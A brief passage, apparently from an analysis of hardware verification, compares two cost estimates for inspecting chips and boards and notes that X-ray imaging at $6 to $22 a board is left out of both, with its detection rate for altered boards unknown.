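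Shavit's estimate counts inspectors, and Baker's counts examined chips and lost output. Neither includes the cost of X-ray imaging, which is $6 to $22 a board on machines that are also used for other work. Adding it would hardly change either estimate. The share of altered boards that the images would reveal is unknown.
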